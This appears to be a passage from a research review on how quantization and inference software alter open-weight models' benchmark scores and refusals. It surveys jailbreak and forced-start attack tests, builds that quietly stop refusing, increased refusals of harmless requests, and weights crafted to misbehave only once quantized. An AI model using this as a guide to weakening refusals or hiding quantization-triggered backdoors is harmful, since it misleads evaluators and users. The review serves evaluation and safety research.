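For some leading open-weight models, the low-bit version is the original release. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 with most of its weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, and applied the rounding during the last stage of training so that the model could adapt to it. Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K2 Thinking, which stores most of its weights as 4-bit integers. It reported the model's benchmark scores at that precision, so they already reflect any loss from rounding.

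A version converted to another format is then the variant, even if it uses as many bits or more. In MXFP4, each weight is one of the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign, multiplied by a scale that 32 weights share. Unpacking these values into a 16-bit file changes nothing, because 16 bits can represent them exactly, but rounding them again does change them. Suppose the largest value in a block is 6 and a tool converts the block to 4-bit integers from −8 to 7. The steps between integers must then be about 0.86 wide (6 ÷ 7), so 0.5 and 1 both become 0.86, even though the file is no smaller.

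Scores for gpt-oss also do not show that MXFP4 is safe for other models. Liu and colleagues applied the format to finished models without further training, and the average score fell by 12 points for the distilled Qwen 32B and 14 points for Qwen 14B. The 7B model's score fell from 63.3% to 2.9%. The lack of further training is probably only part of the reason, because they rounded the weights and also the intermediate results, which gpt-oss does not require.

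## What quantization does to refusals and other safety behaviour

A quantized copy that keeps its scores in mathematics and programming may still answer harmful requests that the original refused, or refuse harmless ones that the original answered. Of the teams that have counted refusals before and after quantization, some found that copies refuse less, others found little change, and a few found copies that refuse more.

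### Conflicting audits

Prasad and Pal (2026) reported the most reassuring results in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They ran nine chat models at 16 bits, as 8-bit GPTQ copies and as 4-bit AWQ copies, at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six AI models judged about 322,000 replies. In seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often against the 4-bit copy than against the original. The clearest loss of safety was in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before quantization, where the attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal see temperature as the larger risk. In the more vulnerable models, many individual verdicts flipped at high temperatures even when the average success rate changed only modestly.

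*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii et al., 2025) evaluates 66 quantized variants of four models on four safety benchmarks. Quantization could weaken safety, and none of the six methods tested was consistently the safest. An earlier version of the study covered Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Of the 4-bit methods in that version, QUIK produced the safest Llama model but the least safe Mistral model.

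That version also included an abliterated Llama, which makes it possible to check whether a benchmark can detect missing refusals. The team's own open-ended questions showed a large drop in safety, but a multiple-choice safety benchmark did not distinguish the abliterated model from the normal one. A quantized copy's good score on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence that it still refuses harmful requests.

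### Fluent builds that stop refusing

Kadadekar's results are much more alarming. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, from six models with one to about seven billion weights. Six are references, each the 16-bit version of a model or the most precise version available, and the other 45 are quantized builds.

Nine builds were hidden dangers, meaning that they kept their text quality but their refusal rate fell by at least ten points. Seven of them were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The last column of the table gives the largest change in refusal rate for any build in each format, as measured by an AI judge.

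| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The percentages are consistent with 220 prompts per build, so the largest change among the Q4_K_M builds is six replies. Even so, one of the six Q4_K_M builds failed Kadadekar's wider set of checks. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B don't count as hidden dangers, because they lost text quality as well as safety.

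Kadadekar counted refusals both by searching for standard phrases and with the AI judge. The two counts differed by 65 points for the Q4_K_M build of Mistral 7B. A phrase search misses unusually worded refusals, and builds that refused less also tended to open their refusals in more varied ways. The list of hidden dangers apparently relies on the phrase search, since it includes a Q3_K_S build whose refusal rate fell by 13.6 points, more than the judge found for any build in that format. But the judge also found changes of more than 50 points among the AWQ and GPTQ builds, so wording can't explain the largest losses. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on about 90% of 11,470 labels, but no person checked them.

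Rounding may not be the only cause of those losses. The refusal rate of Llama 3.2 1B, measured by phrase search, fell by 62 points in the AWQ build and 68 in the GPTQ build, while similarity to reference answers rose by 8.3 and 8.5 points. Rounding rarely improves a model that much, and the two methods choose their rounded values differently, so the similar gains suggest a cause that both builds shared. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama but used other libraries for AWQ and GPTQ. If those libraries applied a different chat template, it could have made answers more direct and refusals rarer. In that case, the builds were still unsafe as Kadadekar ran them, but the results overstate the harm that AWQ and GPTQ do by themselves. That would also help explain why most of Prasad and Pal's AWQ copies were no easier to attack than the originals.

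### Quantization that retrains the model

Some of the largest reported safety losses come from quantization methods that also train the model, rather than only rounding its weights. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods on Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B and concluded that all of them weaken safety. The 16-bit Llama complied with 0.3% of a standard set of harmful requests. Its 4-bit copies complied with 18.5% after AQLM, 16.9% after LLM-QAT and 42.3% after QLoRA. In this study, all three of those methods included training on example conversations.

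That training probably caused most of the loss of safety. The 8-bit copies had rates of 17.1%, 15.1% and 41.7%, so they were not far safer than the 4-bit ones, as they should have been if rounding were the main cause. The content of the examples mattered much more. When the team replaced ten harmless conversations with ten harmful ones, the 4-bit QLoRA copy's rate doubled to 85.3%. Precision did matter below four bits, and the AQLM copy's rate reached 40.1% at two bits.

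AWQ, the fourth method, involves no such training. Chen and colleagues compare the original's 0.3% compliance rate with 42.4% for the 4-bit AWQ copy, but they measured the second figure while varying the sampling settings to draw out unsafe replies. With the same settings, the original complied with 25.1% of the requests. Across the six settings they tried, 4-bit AWQ raised the rate by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points and 8-bit AWQ by 3.4 to 15.9. The 8-bit increases are hard to reconcile with the tiny changes in Kadadekar's 8-bit builds.

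### Opposite shifts in similar models

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B to explain why such audits disagree. Before collecting data for the main tests, Kaya recorded those tests and their decision rules in a private repository, not a public registry. Every prompt went to both the original model and its quantized build. Kaya also ran the same tests on an 8-bit build as a baseline. Because the 8-bit build changed individual verdicts but not the overall rate, Kaya counted only a shift in the rate as an effect of 4-bit rounding.

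Kaya used two kinds of test. The *forced start* supplies the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and measures whether the model continues it. In the *free start*, the model receives a jailbreak prompt and begins the reply itself. The table gives the percentage-point change in harmful or compliant replies for each model's standard 4-bit build.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
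| Forced start, 562 prompts | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start, 400 prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the changes for Qwen2.5-3B (+6.2 points) and Llama (−10.3 points) are statistically significant. If rounding had no net effect, the changed verdicts should split about evenly between the two directions. For Llama, 54 changed from complying to refusing and 13 changed the other way, a split that would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. Llama's 8-bit build changed by only 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

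Llama's 4-bit build also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so the drop does not mean that Llama became better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B's build refused 8.6 points fewer of them. A developer whose product depends on a low rate of needless refusals would therefore see Llama get worse and Qwen3-4B improve.

The size of the Qwen2.5-3B shift is uncertain. Labels from the judge, itself a 4-bit Qwen model, gave 6.2 points, while Kaya's own labels gave 19.4, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The two sets of labels differed mostly on replies that hit the 128-token limit just as the model was starting to comply. The direction is more certain, because a third set of labels, from the safety classifier Llama Guard, also showed an increase.

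Someone who tests several builds on a couple of hundred prompts and reports the largest change will usually overstate it, as Kaya's trial run shows. On the first 200 jailbreak prompts, Llama's build complied 14.5 points less often and Qwen3-4B's build 10.0 points more often. On 400 new prompts, the shifts shrank to 10.3 points for Llama and 3.8 for Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-4B's was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

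Results also varied between builds of the same model. Under a forced start, three plain 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B shifted towards harmful replies by 4.1 to 8.0 points, and an AWQ build shifted by 4.8. The MXFP4 build did not shift towards harmful replies, even though the likelihood it gave the original model's replies fell the most. For Llama under a free start, the MXFP4 build had the largest shift, at −16.0 points, and the AWQ build had none. Llama.cpp's Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, in line with Kadadekar's results for that format.

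The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B also made up the user's next message in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, which no other build in the study did. The 2026 paper *Quantization breaks the format* examines a related weakness in GGUF builds. According to Kaya, Park, Kim and Lee inserted the beginning of a compliant reply into the model's turn and found that the failures at two bits occurred mostly in the smallest models.

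### Errors of the same size with different effects

Shifts like these might occur because the model is fragile, so that any disturbance of a certain size pushes it in the same direction. Or they might depend on the pattern of the rounding errors, meaning which weights go up and which go down. To tell these explanations apart, Kaya built models with altered errors. The four weights from the earlier rounding example, 0.12, −0.33, 0.70 and 0.04, can illustrate the procedure. Rounding turned them into 0.10, −0.30, 0.70 and 0, so the errors are −0.02, +0.03, 0 and −0.04.

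Kaya first added the real errors to the 16-bit weights. This reproduced both shifts (+4.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and −10.7 for Llama), so the cause lay in the weights and not in the software that runs 4-bit files. Kaya then altered the errors in three ways:

- *Mirroring* reverses the sign of every error, so a weight that rounding lowered by 0.02 goes up by 0.02.
- *Shuffling* moves the errors to different weights in the same block. Some builds used random noise of the same overall size instead.
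- *Scaling* halves or doubles every error but leaves the pattern unchanged.

The table applies each change to the example weights and gives the shifts Kaya measured in the real models.

| Version | Example weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | 0.10, −0.30, 0.70, 0 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | 0.14, −0.36, 0.70, 0.08 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
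| Shuffled or random, average of six | 0.15, −0.37, 0.68, 0.04 (one shuffle) | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half size | 0.11, −0.315, 0.70, 0.02 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | 0.08, −0.27, 0.70, −0.04 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

If the models were merely fragile, the mirrored and shuffled errors should have pushed them in the same direction as the real ones. Instead, the shuffled and random errors averaged close to zero and the mirrored errors pushed the other way. Write *s*(*a*) for the shift when the weights are *W* + *aE*, where *W* is the original, *E* is the rounding error, *a* = 1 gives the real build and *a* = −1 the mirrored one. The shift then splits into two parts:

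pattern = [*s*(1) − *s*(−1)] / 2  and  fragility = [*s*(1) + *s*(−1)] / 2.

If fragility were the only cause, *s*(1) and *s*(−1) would be equal and the pattern part would be zero. For Qwen2.5-3B, the pattern part is +4.6 points and the fragility part is +1.6. For Llama, the pattern part is −7.0 and the fragility part is −3.3. Both pattern parts are clearly different from zero, although the mirrored shifts are not significant by themselves. General fragility may still account for up to a third of the shift in Llama.

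The scaled errors support the same conclusion, since the shift grows roughly in proportion to *a*. A perplexity test, which is a common check, would probably miss the change in Llama's half-size build. The build's compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points, but it gave the original's harmless replies a log-likelihood only 0.005 nats per token lower than the original did, a difference of about half a percent in each token's probability.

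The experiment does not show that real rounding is more harmful than random noise. Individual shuffled and random errors moved Llama by −7.3 to +6.5 points, and they average out only because they point in different directions. Kaya ran the full set of controls only where a real build had already shifted, which makes real errors look more powerful than they may typically be. It is safer to treat each build as a new random draw, where the size of the error limits how far refusals can move but does not determine the direction. Two careful audits of different 4-bit builds can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

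### Looking for the cause inside the model

Earlier research traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, which separates prompts the model refuses from those it answers. Kadadekar compared this direction in AWQ and GPTQ builds with the original model's and found the two nearly parallel in every build, including those that had almost stopped refusing. This comparison therefore can't replace running harmful prompts through each build to find the ones whose refusals have changed.

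Kaya instead measured how far each prompt moved the model along the direction. The 4-bit builds moved as expected, towards compliance in Qwen2.5-3B and towards refusal in Llama, and the mirrored builds moved the other way. But several builds whose behaviour had not changed moved nearly as far. Kadadekar also found that neurons associated with safety absorb 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. This was just as true of builds that still refused, so it can't be used to identify the dangerous ones.

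Work on individual prompts has been more successful. Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) found that the refusals lost under 4-bit rounding are those that were weakest in the original model. This helps predict which verdicts will change, and it fits the loss in SmolLM3-3B. It doesn't predict the overall shift, because weak decisions to comply can flip too.

### Other languages and larger models

Safety tests run only in English can miss much of the change caused by quantization. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) gave three models harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. The table shows the percentage of safe replies before and after 4-bit quantization.

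| Build | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, AWQ | 92.9 → 93.7 | 50.9 → 45.3 | 57.1 → 56.0 |
| Gemma 7B, GPTQ | 92.9 → 93.4 | 50.9 → 43.9 | 57.1 → 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ | 83.3 → 80.6 | 15.2 → 9.6 | 31.9 → 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPTQ | 83.3 → 78.7 | 15.2 → 6.9 | 31.9 → 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AWQ | 87.1 → 87.7 | 81.3 → 80.2 | 81.4 → 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPTQ | 87.1 → 87.0 | 81.3 → 74.5 | 81.4 → 72.3 |

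All six builds became less safe in Korean and Arabic, while three became slightly safer in English. The FP8 copies' safety scores changed by no more than 2.5 points in any language. For Llama, the original model's results matter more than quantization, since even the 16-bit version replied safely to only 15% of the Korean requests.

Some of the decline may come from nonsensical replies rather than harmful advice, because Al Hakim and colleagues put unrelated or meaningless replies in a separate category that doesn't count as safe. An 8-bit copy of Gemma made with SmoothQuant produced only invalid or irrelevant text, yet on two English tests the scoring models counted every attack on it as a success. An audit that doesn't separate broken replies from harmful ones will report a model's loss of ability as a loss of safety.

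Al Hakim and colleagues also tested bias by measuring how evenly the models recognised toxic comments about different groups of people, on a scale where about 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores for Llama and Qwen changed by less than 0.01 under every quantization method. Gemma's score fell from 0.487 to 0.412 under AWQ, but the unquantized model was already no better than guessing, so the drop is not evidence of a new bias.

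The largest models in the Kadadekar, Kaya, Chen and Al Hakim studies have about eight billion weights. Al Hakim and colleagues cite Kharinaev's team as finding that larger models behave more consistently across quantization methods. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a 70B model's refusals survive quantization. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with up to 72 billion weights, but they quantized only the key-value cache, where an inference engine stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed.

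In that study, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The precision at which refusals began to collapse differed by up to four bits between model families, so no single setting was safe for all of them. Because engines offer this kind of quantization as an option, a provider can change a model's refusals without changing the downloaded file. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a related paper, attributes some of the collapses to outliers that share a scale with values important for refusal, the same problem that a single large weight causes in ordinary rounding. It also describes a remedy, based on a 20-prompt diagnosis, that recovered up to 97% of the lost safety without retraining.

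### Repairing a quantized model

Researchers have proposed several ways to restore lost refusals in quantized weights. Chen and colleagues give each prompt to the original model and its quantized copy, then train the copy to prefer the original's reply to its own, changing only the weights that matter most for safety. This cut the 4-bit QLoRA copy's compliance with harmful requests from about 42% to 2.4% in 1.2 hours on a GPU. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) and *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) build the repair into the quantization step. Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, projects the quantized weights back towards values associated with safe behaviour.

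Al Hakim and colleagues avoid retraining by leaving the weights most important for safety and fairness unrounded. In their main tests they kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to four, an average of 11.2 bits per weight. That makes the model larger than an ordinary 8-bit copy, which would have needed little repair. The method also made Llama safer than the original in some languages. Its safe replies rose to 66% in Korean and 89% in Arabic, compared with 15% and 32% for the original. Users may welcome the improvement, but the original's results no longer describe the model they are using, so a repaired model needs its own tests, including tests of whether it now refuses harmless requests.

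### Preserved ability as evidence of preserved safety

Some builds in these studies keep their ability but become less safe. Chen and colleagues' 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama 2 scored 6.51 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, compared with 6.65 for the original. Yet it complied with harmful requests up to 17 points more often under the same settings. This is better evidence than Kadadekar's hidden dangers, because MT-Bench measures how useful the answers are, not just whether they are coherent and resemble a reference text.

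Conversely, a quantized model can lose much of its ability to answer questions about safety and still refuse harmful instructions about as often as before. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.5% to 34.7% on multiple-choice safety questions, but its rate of harmful replies to English instructions that a model ought to refuse rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%.

A poor benchmark score is a good reason to reject a quantized build, but passing benchmarks is only weak evidence that its refusals have survived. The case for reusing the original model's refusal results at eight bits is that direct counts of refusals barely changed in Kadadekar's and Kaya's 8-bit builds or in Al Hakim and colleagues' English tests of FP8. Chen and colleagues' 8-bit AWQ copies are the main exception. At four bits, Q4_K_M has the best record, with refusals or compliance, as scored by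 AI judges, changing by less than three points in all eight builds that Kadadekar and Kaya tested. But that is a small sample of small models, and neither study found a property of a build that reliably predicts its refusals. A developer's refusal rate should therefore not be applied to a 4-bit build until someone has compared that build directly with the original. Even at eight bits, reusing results requires trusting the source of the weights, because people can construct weights that behave well at full precision and misbehave only once quantized.

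## The same weights run by different inference software

A model with exactly the weights that evaluators tested can still give different answers on a different inference engine, because engines do the same calculations in different orders and have different default settings. The largest differences in scores have come from the settings.

### Why identical weights can give different text

On paper, the order of addition doesn't matter. In a computer it can, because the computer rounds every intermediate result. In 32-bit arithmetic,

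(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,  but  (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are eight apart, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million after rounding. Most models run in coarser 16-bit formats. In bfloat16, a common one, even 256 + 1 gives 256.

To produce a token, a model computes many long sums, which the inference engine splits into pieces that a graphics processor (GPU) can work on in parallel. Splitting them differently changes the order of addition, which very slightly changes the probabilities of the next token. This usually has no effect because one token is far ahead, but it can change the output when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of the same question. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have"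 led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the runs wrote different words at that point and continued from different text.

Such numerical drift also occurs within a single engine, mainly because of *batching*. A server processes several users' requests together, and how the engine splits its sums depends partly on the number of requests in the batch, which varies with how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues against the common explanation that the drift comes from the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel threads finish, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives identical bits every time.

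The lab sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

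An engine can also offer several ways of computing *attention*, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the attention implementation in vLLM. The generated text changed on 39% to 55% of 256 mathematics problems, depending on the model. When Verma reran one of the models without this change, under 1% of the texts changed.

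### How far drift moves a score

Most of these changes in wording don't affect whether an answer is marked correct. Verma also tested prefix caching, in which an engine stores its computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it for later prompts that start the same way. Turning it on changed 34% to 47% of the outputs across three models, but each model's average accuracy moved by less than a percentage point. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and between 1.1% and 2.9% went from wrong to right.

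If drift is equally likely to help or hurt, its effect on a score is easy to estimate. Suppose a share *c* of the verdicts on *n* questions changes, each in a random direction. The standard deviation of the resulting shift is then

√(*c* / *n*).

If 10% of answers switch between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely, the change in score has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, and 2.2 points on GPQA Diamond, which has 198. A shift several times larger than this probably has a cause other than chance.

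Drift matters most on short tests that require long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran two of R1's distilled models on AIME 2024 with greedy decoding, under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In bfloat16, the standard deviation of the scores was 9.2 points for the distilled Qwen 7B and 4.6 for the distilled Llama 8B, but under two for two ordinary chat models. Long chains of thought contain more near ties between possible next tokens, and AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. The variation almost disappeared when they calculated in 32 bits, which took about twice the memory and time.

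Averaging 64 sampled answers per problem also brought the standard deviation between set-ups below one point for both distilled models. Drift is a major concern for a score from a single greedy run, but a minor one for DeepSeek's own AIME scores, which were averaged over 64 answers.

Batching seems to change few refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) used an automatic scorer to compare three small models' replies to the same prompts under different batch conditions. Kadadekar then read 63 replies that the scorer had flagged as changed and judged only 17 of the changes genuine, a rate of about 0.16% over the whole test. Many of the others were refusals in different words. Across 15 models, automatic labels changed on between 0% and 2.4% of prompts, and changes from complying to refusing were twice as common as the reverse.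 In a smaller test with mixed traffic, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe replies, but these were too rare to produce a detectable change in the overall rate.

### Five engines and a reference

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) is the most careful comparison of engines. It tested five models in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. Every run used 16-bit weights, greedy decoding, the same GPU and one request at a time, which ruled out batching. The researchers also applied each model's chat template themselves, so that the engines could not apply different ones. The table shows the gap in points between the highest and lowest of the six scores.

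| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA Verified | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

Seventeen of the 20 gaps are under six points, and eight are under 1.5. Several of the mid-sized gaps could be due to drift, since the gap between the best and worst of six scores is usually wider than the gap between two scores. On GPQA Diamond, a 3.5-point gap is a difference of seven questions.

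Random drift is unlikely to explain the 16.6-point gap. The distilled Qwen 7B scored 78.47% on GSM8K in the reference and 61.87% in Ollama, and the two gave different answers to 27% of the questions. Even if every one of those differences had changed whether the answer was marked correct, random drift would typically have moved the score by only 1.4 points. The other engines' scores also suggest a specific fault, because SGLang, vLLM and llama.cpp all scored within 0.3 points of the reference. Ollama is built on llama.cpp, so the core calculations are unlikely to explain a 16-point difference between them.

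Pape and colleagues traced most of the gap to two defaults. Ollama added a beginning-of-text marker to every prompt, even in the mode that is supposed to leave prompts unchanged. Removing it raised the distilled Qwen's score by 7.4 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 8.3. LMDeploy also added the marker for the distilled Qwen, and removing it raised the model's score from 73.5% to 78.2%, in line with the other engines. Qwen3 4B, whose template has no such marker, was unaffected. Template faults, which also caused problems for Kimi K2, can be corrected too.

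Ollama's other default was a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. The usual method divides a used token's score by the penalty if the score is positive, so a used token with a score of 10 drops to about 9.1, below an unused token with a score of 9.5. This can keep a chatbot from repeating itself, but a mathematical solution has to repeat its numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the distilled Qwen's score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so they must overlap. Arrieta and colleagues' safety test of the distilled Llama 70B used Ollama's defaults, so the same penalty probably affected the replies they scored.

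The remaining causes are numerical, including prefix caching, the precision of intermediate sums and the way LMDeploy breaks exact ties between tokens. Changing these one at a time moved GSM8K scores by at most about one point and GPQA scores by up to 3.5 points, in no consistent direction. Random sampling did not remove the larger gap, because a wrong setting shifts every run in the same direction and averaging can't cancel the shift. At a temperature of 0.7, the distilled Qwen still scored only 61.7% in Ollama.

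Safety results varied too. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the rate of successful attacks on the distilled Qwen differed by 8.9 points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted consistently. Pape and colleagues treat the choice of engine as a security variable. They may be right, but the difference is only about nine requests, and they traced causes only for GSM8K and GPQA. It could come from Ollama's default settings, drift in a model that complies with about half the requests anyway, or both.

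### Defaults that nobody chose

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, estimated how much of the variation that users see comes from the software itself. They ran three models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on six tests of knowledge and social bias, using five frameworks: Transformers, its simplified "pipeline" interface, LangChain (which wraps that pipeline in more code), vLLM and Ollama. They began with greedy decoding and matched settings, then let more things vary. The table gives the variance of scores between frameworks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of the final total that each step adds.

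| What could differ | Variance | Share added |
|---|---|---|
| Framework only, greedy decoding | 0.00074 | 39% |
| Random sampling as well, with matched settings | 0.00112 | 20% |
| Each framework's own sampling settings | 0.00118 | 3% |
| Each framework's own length limit | 0.00190 | 38% |

The framework therefore accounts for about 39% of the out-of-the-box variability. Masoudian and colleagues warn that this is not an exact causal split, because the steps can interact.

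The limit on output length matters almost as much as the framework. By default, vLLM stopped after 16 tokens and Transformers after 20, while Ollama had no limit. A limit of 16 or 20 tokens leaves enough room for a single-letter answer but not for working through a problem. Verma found that Qwen3-8B scored 1.4% on GSM8K with a limit of 16 tokens and 93.2% with 1,024.

Much of the 39% is probably correctable as well. LangChain used the same engine and weights as the reference, but its handling of prompts changed the 1B Llama's scores by an average of 4.9 points. The scores changed by 0.1 points with vLLM, which does its own calculations. Ollama's results also include the effect of converting the weights to another file format.

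On Qwen2.5-1.5B, vLLM's scores differed from the reference by an average of 2.5 points. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to numerical differences in vLLM's attention code, but a mismatched repetition penalty seems more likely. They list this model's default penalty as 1.1 in Transformers and 1.0 in vLLM, and they don't mention matching it in the greedy runs. In the sampled runs, where they did match it, the model's average difference across frameworks on factual tests fell by more than half. Random numerical differences should also nearly cancel out on their larger tests, some of which have more than 10,000 questions, and the other two models showed almost no difference in vLLM.

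### When the engine can change a conclusion

Rankings usually hold if the models being compared run in the same engine. Pape and colleagues ranked their five models on each benchmark in each engine, and the order matched the reference in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was a close result on GPQA, where Qwen3 4B led the distilled Qwen 7B by five questions in the reference but trailed it by one in LMDeploy.

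But people often compare a score they measured themselves with one from somebody else's paper. In the reference, Llama 3.1 8B beats the distilled Qwen on GSM8K by 84.2% to 78.5%. Someone who ran Llama in Ollama, got 74.3% and compared it with Qwen's published 78.5% would conclude that Qwen was better. The 19 out of 20 figure doesn't cover such comparisons, because it compares models within one engine at a time.

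Whether a model meets a pass mark can also depend on the inference software. With a pass mark of 75% on GSM8K, the distilled Qwen would pass in four of the six implementations and fail in LMDeploy and Ollama. A regulator could not tell from the verdict alone whether the model or the software caused the failure. Even a score ten points above the pass mark in the reference implementation would not have guaranteed this model a pass in Ollama.

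A gap of one or two points between engines on a few hundred questions is no reason to doubt a result. An evaluator who sees one can look at which verdicts changed before searching for a cause. If the changes split about evenly between gains and losses, drift is enough to explain the gap. If nearly all are losses, a setting is probably wrong.

Whether a fault shows up also depends on the test. CAISI checked its set-ups for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 partly by reproducing the developers' GPQA scores. When Pape and colleagues removed Ollama's extra marker and repetition penalty one at a time in the distilled Qwen, the GPQA score rose by only 2.0 and 1.5 points, far less than on GSM8K. LMDeploy's extra marker lowered the GSM8K score by 4.7 points but had no effect on GPQA. A matching GPQA score is therefore weak evidence that the prompts and settings are right.

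### Finding out which engine an evaluator used

Readers often can't tell which engine produced a published score. Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines and hosted services, and searched more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. Using an AI model and checking samples of its work by hand, they identified 9,018 papers whose researchers had run open-weight models to generate text. Only 36% of the 2,257 papers that offered no code named the engine. Most of the others linked to a code repository, but only 63% of the 6,098 GitHub repositories the team inspected listed the software needed to run the code, and those lists don't always specify exact versions.

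Pape and colleagues recommend that evaluators report the engine and its version, the exact model file, the hardware, how the template was handled and all the generation settings. Reporting these takes almost no effort and would reveal the causes of the largest gaps they found. They also ask for results on individual questions, so that others can check whether the verdicts that changed mostly changed in the same direction.

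The inference engines vLLM and SGLang now offer modes that try to remove this drift by keeping the order of calculations fixed. When Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose scores had changed with batching, 22 changed again in standard vLLM and none changed in its batch-invariant mode. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test in *Vosti*, comparing the raw scores for every possible next token bit by bit. The vLLM mode passed every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but both engines' modes had mismatches in every kind of test on Gemma 3 4B. Their own engine, which they partly verified by mathematical proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

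These modes are also slow. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured in *Detent* that existing modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as usual, while their own method takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Providers therefore have a reason to leave them off, although the slowdown is shrinking. Batch-invariant calculations can still give different results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tries to solve this by restricting the arithmetic to operations that every GPU rounds identically. Making Ollama perfectly repeatable would still not fix the wrong answers caused by its repetition penalty.

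## Kimi K2 and other models served by different providers

People who buy access to a model usually can't see which engine, chat template or default settings the provider uses, whereas anyone who runs Ollama can look up its repetition penalty and turn it off. The best-documented example is Moonshot's Kimi K2 family. Moonshot built and published a test of how faithfully other companies serve K2, and outsiders have used it to trace some of the faults to their causes.

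The test focuses on tool calls because K2 is known largely for them. An *agent*, a model that works through a task by calling tools such as a web search, may make dozens of calls, and one failed call can spoil the steps that follow.

### How the K2 Vendor Verifier works

Moonshot AI says in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that it created the K2 Vendor Verifier because K2's performance varied between providers and customers had no easy way to check it. The company wanted people to choose providers on performance as well as price and speed. The test contains 4,000 requests, half of which are public, together with the official API's responses.

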